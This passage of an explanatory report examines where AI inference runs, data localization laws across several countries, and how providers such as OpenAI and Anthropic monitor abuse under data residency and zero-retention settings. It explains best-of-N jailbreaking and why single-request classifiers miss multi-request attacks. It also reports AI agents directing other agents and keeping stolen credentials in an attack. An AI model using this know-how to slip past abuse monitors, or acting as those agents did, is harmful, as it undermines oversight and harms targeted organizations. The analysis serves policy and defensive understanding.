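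Customers who choose fast modes care about speed more than most, so these modes are a useful test. OpenAI does not offer fast mode with European data residency for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol. Astra's even faster Ultrafast mode is available only with US or global processing. A company in Paris that wants Astra at full speed must therefore let its requests leave Europe, even though they might spend an extra 80 or 90 ms crossing the Atlantic and back. GPT-6.1 Sol, however, has an Ultrafast mode that works with European residency.

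Anthropic offers even less choice to customers who buy directly from it. Its *Data residency* lists two settings for where inference runs, "us" and "global", and only the United States for stored data. Global is the default, and Anthropic recommends it for better performance and availability. That advice makes sense if waiting for an available chip adds more delay than distance does, as the tests of Claude 3 Haiku from seven Amazon regions suggested for the slowest requests.

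Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more to keep inference in a fixed location. Anthropic's surcharge applies to US-only inference on Claude 4.6 and later models, and OpenAI's applies to eligible models released since March 5, 2026. Anthropic's customers are paying for the restriction, which stops the company from using spare capacity elsewhere when American data centers are busy. Distance can't explain the surcharge, because American customers pay it to keep requests in their own country, where signals have the shortest trip and Anthropic likely has plenty of chips.

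However, the 10% may not match what that restriction costs the companies. OpenAI's surcharge is the same for every region, including those where it promises only to store data, and Canada and Singapore probably don't cost exactly the same to serve. Some customers must legally keep data in one place and have few other suppliers, so the companies may be charging what those customers will pay.

Amazon handles the trade-off by letting customers decide how widely it may route their requests. For Claude models on its service, the region depends on the web address the customer uses or on an "inference profile", a setting that can cover several regions. A wider profile gives Amazon more places to find idle chips, while a narrower one keeps requests closer to the customer but leaves them more exposed to a local shortage. The Indian service for OpenAI's models is a compromise that routes requests only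 within India. Mumbai and Hyderabad are only about 620 km apart, so sending a request from one to the other adds almost no delay.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

Supporters of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi have cited low latency as one of its benefits. The presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled the plans in May 2025. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the campus. OpenAI makes a similar claim about the campus's first large computing cluster in *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

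The latency claim is correct. A round trip over 3,200 km takes at least 32 ms, or around 48 ms if the cables are as indirect as those to Virginia. Either is fast enough for every use of a large language model discussed so far. The population figure is too high. By a rough count of national populations, the circle contains about 2.4 billion people, or 30% of the world. It includes most of India, Pakistan, the Middle East and northeast Africa, but misses nearly all of China, Southeast Asia and western Europe.

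About half of those people live in India, so a company that only wanted to be near them would build there. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) emphasizes the Gulf's other attractions, cheap energy and capital, at a time when American grids were running short of power and European ones were slow to add it. Gulf investors can raise money more cheaply than American cloud companies and have more appetite for speculative projects. Access to capital matters because the first 1-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, a twelfth of the investment in the entire 775-project dataset.

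The project also needed American permission. Patel and colleagues report that an agreement with the US let G42, the Emirati company leading the project, import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, keep 20% and pass the rest to US companies. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in US data centers in exchange for access to American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Without such an agreement, a country with the same location and electricity could not have built the campus.

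US companies will also operate most of the UAE campus. SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) says that G42 will build the first cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle, a US cloud company, will operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce says that computing on the wider campus is reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers, and that the US and UAE governments will work together to check customers' identities.

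The original plan was for a single site of 26 square kilometers, but war has made that riskier. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, people familiar with the project told Reuters that the later phases would probably be spread across the country, with some facilities underground, as The Straits Times reported. G42 said work was going as planned. Spreading out the facilities protects the machines from missiles but makes no practical difference to latency or to which government has territorial authority over them.

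Khazna, G42's data center company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings are being tested before they enter normal service, so the regional processing that OpenAI already sells in the UAE presumably runs in other data centers. Two hundred megawatts is 4% of the planned total. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

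If the campus eventually serves the hospital in Mumbai, doctors there could receive the first words of a summary about 200 ms sooner than they would from Virginia. India would have no more authority over the machines, because they would still be in a foreign country.

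## What do data localization rules require of an AI service?

Few data localization rules require an AI model to run in the same country as its users. Most control where a company stores records or set conditions for sending personal data abroad, so a service that runs its models in another country can usually comply. The rules that do require inference to happen domestically mainly apply to government customers and a small number of designated companies.

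A single request produces several kinds of data, and the same rule can treat them differently. These include the prompt, the output, temporary copies in the server's memory, the safety filter's classifier score, and any safety log. A law that allows inference abroad may still stop the provider from keeping a safety log there.

### Local copies and local storage

Russia's Federal Law 242-FZ, in force since September 2015, requires companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia. At first, companies could generally comply by keeping the main copy in Russia and another abroad. An amendment in force since July 1, 2025 forbids them from using foreign databases when they collect the data. They can still send it abroad afterwards if they notify the regulator, Roskomnadzor. A chatbot that first records a Russian user's prompt in a database in Virginia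 therefore breaks the law, even if it copies the prompt to Moscow a second later. The law refers to databases, so it is less clear whether it covers a prompt that a foreign server holds in memory for ten seconds and never saves.

Vietnam's Decree 53 of 2022 required domestic companies to keep certain user data in Vietnam for at least 24 months. A foreign company had to do so only if the Ministry of Public Security ordered it to, after someone had used its service to break the law and the company had failed to cooperate. The data included account names, times of use and IP addresses, which help identify the user in a safety log. Vietnam has since replaced the cybersecurity law behind the decree, effective July 2026.

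India has a looser rule for system logs. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has told companies to keep them for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction. CERT-In later explained that companies may store the logs abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time.

The Reserve Bank of India is much stricter about payments. Since 2018, it has required payment companies to store full transaction data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but they must delete the data there within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. A payment company could probably use a fraud-checking model in Singapore, but the model's provider could not keep the transactions there in a 30-day abuse log.

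### A rule that would keep inference in the country

India's new data protection rules could require some organizations to process data in India as well as store it there. The duty applies to "significant data fiduciaries", organizations the government designates because of the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, these organizations must keep certain categories of personal data and related traffic data in India. The government will choose the categories on expert advice.

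If a category of data is on the list, a model that reads it has to run in India, and the prompts, outputs and temporary copies have to stay there. Traffic data would probably include a record of who sent a request and when. The rules were published in November 2025, but according to The Leaflet's *India's new Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, most duties, including this one, start in mid-2027, after an 18-month transition.

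### Conditions on sending data abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not generally require companies to keep personal data in Europe, but they need a legal ground under its fifth chapter to transfer it elsewhere. The simplest ground is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, a company can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission, but it must first check that the other country's laws don't undermine them. There are also narrow exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented to the transfer.

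These conditions apply to inference too, because the GDPR's definition of processing covers any operation on personal data, however brief. A hospital in Lyon that sends a patient's notes to a model in Virginia transfers personal data even if the server deletes the text right after answering. The conditions also apply to outputs and safety logs that concern an identifiable person. A classifier score becomes personal data when it is attached to a particular doctor's account.

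The EU's adequacy decision for the United States, dated July 10, 2023, covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and promised to follow its rules. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the EU's General Court upheld the new one in September 2025.

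A US Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, has reopened the dispute by allowing the president more control over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework against American companies. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, argues that the FTC is no longer independent, with major implications for transfers. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who brought the two earlier cases, has announced a lawsuit, according to Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026). But Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that a US and a European official both told a conference in November that the ruling does not threaten the framework. European customers can still rely on it, but they have reason to prepare for another annulment.

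China requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large amounts of personal data to store the data they collect in China within the country. It also sets conditions on exporting personal data. Since March 2024, a company that is not a critical infrastructure operator has needed a government security assessment to export the ordinary personal data of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. Below those levels, it usually needs a standard contract or a certificate, but it needs neither for the ordinary data of fewer than 100,000 people. A foreign-hosted medical chatbot would therefore need an assessment if it handled the sensitive data of more than 10,000 Chinese patients in a year.

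China's 2023 measures on generative AI services contain no storage rule of their own. They require companies that serve the public to protect prompts and usage records, and to keep records and report to the authorities when users break the law. China's cybersecurity law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A company in China must therefore keep some of the evidence that a European or Indian customer might ask its provider to delete.

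### Bans aimed at named countries

The US Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data, in effect since April 2025, restricts access to Americans' data by "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran, and by people and companies tied to them. It applies above certain amounts, such as health data on more than 10,000 Americans or genetic data on more than 100. The rule does not require the data to stay in the United States, so an American company can run a model on it in Germany.

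The rule bans some deals, such as selling the data, and allows others only under strict security requirements. If an AI health service hired reviewers in China to read a safety log with prompts from 15,000 American patients, it would have to meet those requirements, which are designed to stop the reviewers from seeing the data in usable form. The rule would still apply if the service removed the patients' names or encrypted the log. It would not cover most classifier scores. A score for suspected fraud, for example, reveals nothing about anyone's health.

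India's government has a similar power. According to SFLC.in's *DPDP Rules, 2025*, the 2023 data protection act generally allows transfers abroad but lets the government restrict transfers to any country it names. Stricter laws, such as the payments rule, still apply.

### The EU's proposal for public purchasing

The strictest European terms are in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a proposal on what governments may buy that the European Commission published on June 3, 2026. It was still a proposal on November 18, when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act would apply one year after entering into force, so no public body will have to comply before the end of 2027.

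CADA has four "assurance levels" for cloud services, and an AI model that a public body rents from a cloud company would probably fall under them. Under the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), customer data must remain exclusively in the EU from level 1 upwards, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. The rule covers data the company processes as well as data it stores, including metadata and telemetry (technical data a service reports about its own operation). This wording is broad enough to cover temporary copies, safety logs and even classifier scores that don't identify anyone.

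At level 2, the staff who provide the service must work in the EU, and foreign companies must prevent another country or their own foreign owners from accessing customer data. Level 3 requires staff to be EU citizens and companies to be European-owned, though companies from approved countries are exempt from the ownership rule. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), level 4 removes that exemption and also requires European control of the software.

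One criterion at levels 2 and 3 bars data generated by using the service from leaving the EU "in any case", so the public body apparently cannot make an exception. If that data includes safety logs, an American developer could not compare them with logs from elsewhere, even if a European ministry asked it to.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require at least level 1 for public bodies. National governments would assess which activities contribute to public order, in sectors such as health, energy and defense, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. A public hospital in Lyon might need level 3 for its patient records. It could avoid the requirement if no adequate approved service existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost were disproportionate. Private hospitals could choose to do similar assessments, and the Commission could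 later make these compulsory.

The Commission mentions low-latency computing as one reason to build more data centers in Europe. But the criteria for the four levels concern location, staff, ownership and security, so a server's 10 ms latency would not help it qualify for a higher level.

The table compares the main rules for a request that contains the kind of personal data each one covers.

| Rule | Prompts and outputs | Temporary copies | Safety logs | Classifier scores |
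|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 242-FZ | Record in Russia first | Unclear | Record in Russia first | Only if linked to a person |
| India, payments | Store only in India | Abroad for up to 24 hours | Store only in India | Probably not covered |
| India, designated organizations (from 2027) | Stay in India | Stay in India | Stay in India | Only if linked to a person |
| EU, GDPR | May leave on conditions | May leave on conditions | May leave on conditions | Only if linked to a person |
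| China | May leave on conditions | May leave on conditions | May leave on conditions | Only if linked to a person |
| US, bulk data | Restricted for named countries | Restricted for named countries | Restricted for named countries | Rarely covered |
| EU, CADA level 2 (proposed) | Stay in the EU, with an exception | Stay in the EU, with an exception | Stay in the EU, perhaps with no exception | Stay in the EU, perhaps with no exception |

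### When a reviewer abroad opens a record

A company can store a safety log in one country and let someone in another country read it. The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out its own test in *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). Under that test, a transfer occurs when an organization subject to the GDPR for the processing in question sends data, or makes it available, to a separate organization outside the European Economic Area.

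Viewing a record on a screen is enough to count as a data transfer. According to JD Supra's *Updated EU Data Transfers Guidance*, a company can make data available by creating an account, accepting a request for remote access or sharing a file's password. Read literally, this means a transfer occurs when a reviewer gets access, even if they never open the record.

When an employee reads company data while abroad, this does not count as a transfer, because the employee is not a separate organization from the company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig applies this both to employees who live abroad and to those who are traveling. But JD Supra's *EDPB Adopts Draft Guidelines* notes that two companies in the same corporate group can count as separate organizations.

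Suppose a developer's Irish subsidiary holds a flagged prompt from the hospital in Lyon. The legal requirements for reviewing it depend on who employs the reviewer. If one of the subsidiary's own reviewers opens it while visiting Manila, there is no transfer, although the subsidiary remains responsible for keeping the text secure. If a reviewer at the American parent company opens it in San Francisco, there is a transfer, which is lawful if the parent has joined the Data Privacy Framework. A review contractor in Manila would need standard contractual clauses, because the Philippines has no adequacy decision.

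If someone in Rome types a question directly into an American company's chatbot, that is not a transfer under the EDPB's test, because the sender is a private individual. The GDPR may still apply to the company, but its chapter on transfers does not cover that step.

Regulators have applied these rules to remote access. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. TikTok accepted that remote access was a transfer, but argued that standard contractual clauses and its own security measures protected the data. It appealed the decision.

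Some other countries take similar positions. China's internet regulator treats data stored in China as exported if someone overseas can search or retrieve it. The US rule on bulk data defines access to include viewing. The Reserve Bank of India is more relaxed and lets payment companies look up stored transactions from abroad for tasks such as handling disputed charges. India's general data protection rules do not settle whether viewing counts as a transfer.

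### What the hospital in Mumbai has to keep in India

Indian law currently allows the hospital to send patient notes abroad. Rules from 2011 treat medical records as sensitive personal data. The hospital may transfer them if the recipient protects them as well as Indian law requires, and if either the patient has agreed or the transfer is necessary for the hospital's contract with the patient. Summarizing the notes for the doctor's convenience may not be strictly necessary, so asking patients for consent is safer.

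The new rules replace these conditions on May 13, 2027. DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15* reproduces the official text, under which personal data "may be transferred outside the territory of India". But if a transfer makes data available to a foreign state, its agencies or anyone under its control, the hospital must meet whatever requirements the Indian government sets by order. A private American developer is not normally under the US government's control, but it might have to hand over records to an American court, so a future order could affect it.

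| Data | May it leave India? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and temporary copies with patient data | Yes | Until May 2027: equal protection, plus consent or contractual need. After that: any government order on foreign states |
| Safety logs with patient data | Yes | The same |
| The hospital's system logs | Yes | The hospital can produce them for CERT-In and keeps them for 180 days |
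| Classifier scores linked to a patient or doctor | Yes | The general data protection rules in force at the time |
| Statistics that identify nobody | Yes | None under these rules |
| Data in a reserved category, if the government designates the hospital | No, from May 2027 | None |

The last row is the main legal risk for a large hospital. If the government designated the hospital and required medical records to stay in India, OpenAI's own Indian option would no longer be enough, because it covers storage but not inference. Amazon's service, which runs OpenAI's models only in India, could still comply if its abuse logs and reviewers' access also stayed in the country. A government hospital already has less choice, since India's IT ministry requires approved cloud providers to keep government data in India.

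### The case for localization

Supporters of localization want domestic authorities to be able to enforce their own laws. A court can order the seizure of a server on its territory, and a company with local staff and equipment has more to lose if it ignores a regulator. In July 2021, the Reserve Bank of India barred Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because it had broken the payments rule. The bank lifted the ban eleven months later, after Mastercard complied.

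The Reserve Bank's power over Mastercard came from the company's need for permission to operate in India, not from having servers there. Russia had no LinkedIn servers to seize in 2016, but it still ordered telecom companies to block the site when LinkedIn refused to comply with 242-FZ. Both governments could punish a company that kept its data abroad, but neither case shows that local storage helps investigators get records, which is the benefit that would matter for AI oversight.

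Localization might also protect data from foreign governments. This works poorly if a foreign company operates the local server, because its home country can still give it orders. CADA tries to solve this with ownership rules at its upper levels. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants to go further by removing the exceptions that let customer data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3, and by closing level 3 to companies under foreign control. The law firm CMS takes the other side, arguing in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* that exposure to American orders is more complicated than a division between EU and non-EU companies.

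Fear of losing a service has become another argument for data localization. Nine days after the Commission published CADA, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* treats this as proof of Europe's dependence. The incident shows the risk of relying on a foreign supplier, but keeping European prompts in Frankfurt would not have prevented the suspension. To avoid losing access, a customer needs a supplier that cannot be forced to switch the model off, or a copy of the model it can run itself.

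The EU already depends heavily on foreign cloud companies. The Commission reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and that three foreign companies now have more than 70%. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that CADA is more likely to preserve this situation than change it. Level 1 requires data to stay in the EU, but the large American companies have data centers there and could qualify.

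### The case against localization

Localization costs money because companies have to duplicate equipment and staff. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) simulated the effects of enacted or proposed data rules and projected GDP losses of 0.1% in India, 0.4% in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. These estimates include the effects of related privacy rules and predate today's AI services. The 10% that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for keeping inference in one place is more recent evidence, though it measures a price rather than a cost to the economy.

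Under CADA, public bodies would not know which level they need until governments finish their assessments, and Inside Global Tech expects some to delay moving to the cloud until then. Governments could also choose different levels for the same activity, so a company might have to meet several sets of requirements across Europe.

Localization can also weaken security. In *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity*, Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo compared strict localization with ISO 27002, a widely used security standard. They concluded that localization would interfere with 13 of the standard's 14 groups of controls, for example by preventing a company from using foreign specialists or comparing attacks across countries. They analyzed what companies could no longer do, and did not show that localized data is stolen more often.

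About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, for example, Ukraine's parliament lifted restrictions that had kept government data on servers in the country. Agencies then moved data to clouds elsewhere in Europe, and an early Russian missile strike hit a government data center. The restrictions had protected the data from foreign governments in peacetime, but keeping them would have left it within range of Russian missiles.

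For AI oversight, the most important objection to localization is that it splits the evidence of misuse. Suppose a developer investigates anyone who sends at least 20 suspicious requests in a week, and someone sends 30 in one week, split equally between accounts in India, Europe and the United States. The developer would investigate if a combined log showed all 30, but not if three separate logs showed ten each.

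A developer could recover some of that ability by running the same classifier in every region and sharing only patterns that identify nobody, such as the wording of a new attack. This works for spotting a common technique, but less well for connecting one person's accounts, which requires identifying information such as a payment card or an IP address. That information is usually personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people it describes. A developer that also holds the list of account names would rarely be in that position.

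Rules that require only a local copy cause fewer of these problems. If a developer keeps one copy of its log in India and another in the United States, Indian authorities can get the records under Indian law and the developer can still look for patterns across countries. But the developer then has two copies to protect, and a government that wants the records for political reasons can get them just as easily.

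### Customers who go further than the law

The Mumbai hospital's demand that its content stay in India is stricter than current Indian law, and such demands are common. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) lists ten places where customers can store their data, including Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. None of those four has a general law requiring private companies to keep data in the country. Russia and China, which have two of the best-known localization laws, are not on the list, because OpenAI does not offer its services there. OpenAI's storage options therefore reflect customer demand more than legal requirements.

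Customers have good reasons to be cautious. A European company that relies on the Data Privacy Framework could lose its legal basis for transferring data if a court annuls the framework, and moving a large system at short notice would be expensive. An Indian hospital does not yet know which data the government will require to stay in India. Many buyers also copy requirements from standard contracts, and a blanket ban on sending data abroad is easier to write and check than a list of lawful conditions.

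However, data residency services can cover less than customers realize. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) offered European storage to ChatGPT's business customers in February 2025, but an update did not add in-region inference for eligible customers until January 2026. During those eleven months, a German company could store its chats in Europe but had no guarantee that inference happened there. Any inference in the United States would have been a transfer under the GDPR, so the company still needed a legal ground for transfers, which it may have hoped to avoid.

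A contract can also restrict monitoring that the law allows. If the hospital's contract bans all access from abroad, a reviewer in California cannot open a flagged prompt, even if the patient has consented and Indian law permits the transfer. The developer then has to hire a reviewer in India, rely on automated checks there, or leave the prompt unread.

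## What can a provider monitor when a customer restricts where data is stored and processed?

A provider can check every request as it arrives, wherever the customer wants the data kept. But it often loses the stored text that would let it connect one request with another, and sometimes its staff lose permission to read anything. OpenAI loses the stored text because of a contract term. Customers that want their data stored outside the United States usually have to accept a setting that keeps their text out of the company's abuse logs.

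One such setting is zero data retention (ZDR), under which a provider keeps none of a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. The provider is the company that runs the service, which may be a cloud company rather than the model's developer.

### What each kind of monitoring needs

An automatic classifier needs brief access to the readable text and some computing power near the model. It stores nothing, so it works in any region that can run the model. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the classifier can detect when a conversation drifts from chemistry homework to nerve agents. It can't connect that conversation with another one that the same person starts an hour later.

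Some attackers take advantage of this gap. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of versions, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

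Anthropic gives this attack as a reason to keep prompts for a while, but a provider could probably catch it without them. The filter would reject about 297 of the 300 versions, and that many rejections would make the account stand out. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so it could count the rejections. The count would miss any attempts that the model itself refuses without triggering the classifier.

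Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contains a better argument for keeping text. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be scored as harmless, so a count of harmful scores would miss the pattern. To see a possible cyberattack, the provider needs both texts, or descriptions detailed enough to connect them. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says more generally in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behavior over time unless it remembers something.

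Human review requires readable text and a reviewer who is allowed to read it by law and under the contract. Reviewers matter because classifiers make mistakes. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and someone who knows the customer's business can often tell them apart. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated businesses accept the need for a human reviewer but want to use their own employee. These businesses handle privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports that only certain people may see.

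### What OpenAI keeps when data stays outside the United States

A customer that chooses OpenAI's US region can keep the default 30-day abuse logs, which include prompts, responses and classifier results. As of November 2026, every other region requires a different setting, which OpenAI has to approve.

Outside the United States and Europe, customers choose between ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep the customer's content out of the abuse logs, and a safety team at OpenAI would see the same thing under either. Modified Abuse Monitoring lets OpenAI store conversations so that the customer's software can return to them later, while ZDR turns off that storage for the main text services.

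OpenAI offers two further options in Europe. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its reviewers may read it. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests in encrypted logs. Only software examines those logs, unless the law requires a person to do so.

| Setting | Regions outside the US that accept it | Content kept to detect abuse | Can OpenAI's reviewers read it? |
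|---|---|---|---|
| Default logs | None | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Yes |
| Safety Retention | Europe | Flagged content | Yes |
| Private Retention | Europe | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Only if the law requires it |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | All | None, except certain flagged images | Only those images |

If the hospital in Mumbai chooses OpenAI's Indian region with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's classifiers still check each request and can block it. OpenAI also keeps "system data", metadata that includes account details, usage statistics and billing information, and its promise about location does not cover this. OpenAI could see from California that the hospital's traffic doubled at three in the morning, and probably how many requests the classifiers flagged, but it could not go back and read the requests.

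OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and if a classifier detects a possible case, the company keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR. US law requires it to report apparent cases, as OpenAI explains. The hospital's clinical photographs of children would be scanned too, so a mistaken match could send a patient's image to a reviewer.

OpenAI may also keep an encrypted numerical form of a long prompt on the chips' local storage for up to 24 hours. This cache speeds up later requests by avoiding processing the same prompt twice, but it can't replace an abuse log.

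Customers with either setting become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. For the hospital, this means keeping its own record of what doctors ask and having someone check it. If it keeps no record, nobody will be able to reconstruct a pattern of misuse later.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models with advance written notice. It can then apply Private Retention or, where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, Safety Retention. An investigation that starts with this change can use only text that arrives afterward, because the earlier text no longer exists.

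### The dispute over retention in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 be retained for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule covered every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In practice it affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already kept other customers' conversations, though these businesses could keep ZDR for older models.

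Under the policy, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

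Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, chose not to run its verified tests of the model because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions. In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. It still called retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, as Axios reported.

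OpenAI instead promised on August 19, about a week after that report, to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A day after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning its own change.

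Anthropic announced that change, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, on September 1. Until the system was ready, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic has since extended this temporary option to Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the option mainly to a business's own internal applications. The company's classifiers still check all traffic as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

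This temporary option is hard to reconcile with the argument for the June rule. For several months, Anthropic let some large customers use models without the monitoring across requests that it had said those models needed. It may have judged that established businesses with known staff were unlikely to misuse the models. Commercial pressure was also strong, since businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

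### Monitoring text that the customer holds

Both systems separate storing the text from analyzing it. After the model answers, the service saves the prompt and response to storage the customer controls. Automated software then looks for patterns across recent traffic and raises an alert. The text can stay in the customer's country if the storage is there, but the software must be able to read it.

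The table compares what the companies have announced.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | On the customer's infrastructure under ZDR; the August preview also described storage at OpenAI | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
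| What reaches the provider | The type and severity of the risk | The customer's report after its review |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer, which may share text with OpenAI | The customer's security team |
| Status in November 2026 | An option in OpenAI's documentation, for approved customers | Public beta for eligible customers |

OpenAI's early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By November, its documentation cited the white paper and a set-up guide, and required customers using the system with ZDR to provide their own storage. For Private Retention, in which OpenAI stores the logs, the documentation allows human review when the law requires it. This appears to conflict with the August promise that only customers would hold the keys, unless the review relies on the customer's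 cooperation.

Anthropic's system opened to eligible customers on November 23. When it detects a risk, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team then reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

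OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in who learns of a problem first. OpenAI receives a signal directly and can use it to decide whether to act against an account, even if the customer does nothing. The system Anthropic announced sends alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do next. Anthropic may also learn that an alert exists, because the detection software runs on its own platform, but it has not promised customers the kind of automatic enforcement signal that OpenAI describes.

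That difference would matter most if the customer were the attacker. In September, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the attackers in such a case also controlled the review, they would be reviewing their own activity. Anthropic limits this risk by deciding which customers are eligible and still checking each request. The system is better suited to cases where the customer is the victim, such as when someone steals a password, an employee is dishonest, or an agent breaks into a database without instructions.

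Neither system hides the text from the provider's software. DeepLearning.AI notes in its comparison that a company can bar its employees from reading something while its programs still decrypt and read it. When the comparison appeared, neither company had explained how its program would do this or published an independent audit. A customer's trust therefore depends on what the program can send out and who can change it.

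Some technical safeguards could reduce the need for trust. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Sai Deep Tetali proposes combining encryption with confidential computing so that customers can verify which software handles their data. Software updates, appeals and incidents remain difficult to handle. When a new kind of attack appears, the provider wants to update its detector within hours, but a cautious bank may want to inspect any new program that can read its files, which could leave its monitoring out of date for two weeks if the inspection takes that long.

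Gogia describes the August disagreement as one about evidence. OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case file and the provider to hold only the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate for itself. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. In CBINEWS's account, Gogia warns that ZDR shifts the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank has a security team that can do this, but a hospital with two IT staff may not know what to do with an alert about biological weapons, especially if the prompt came from its own infectious disease department.

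### One stolen credential in three regions

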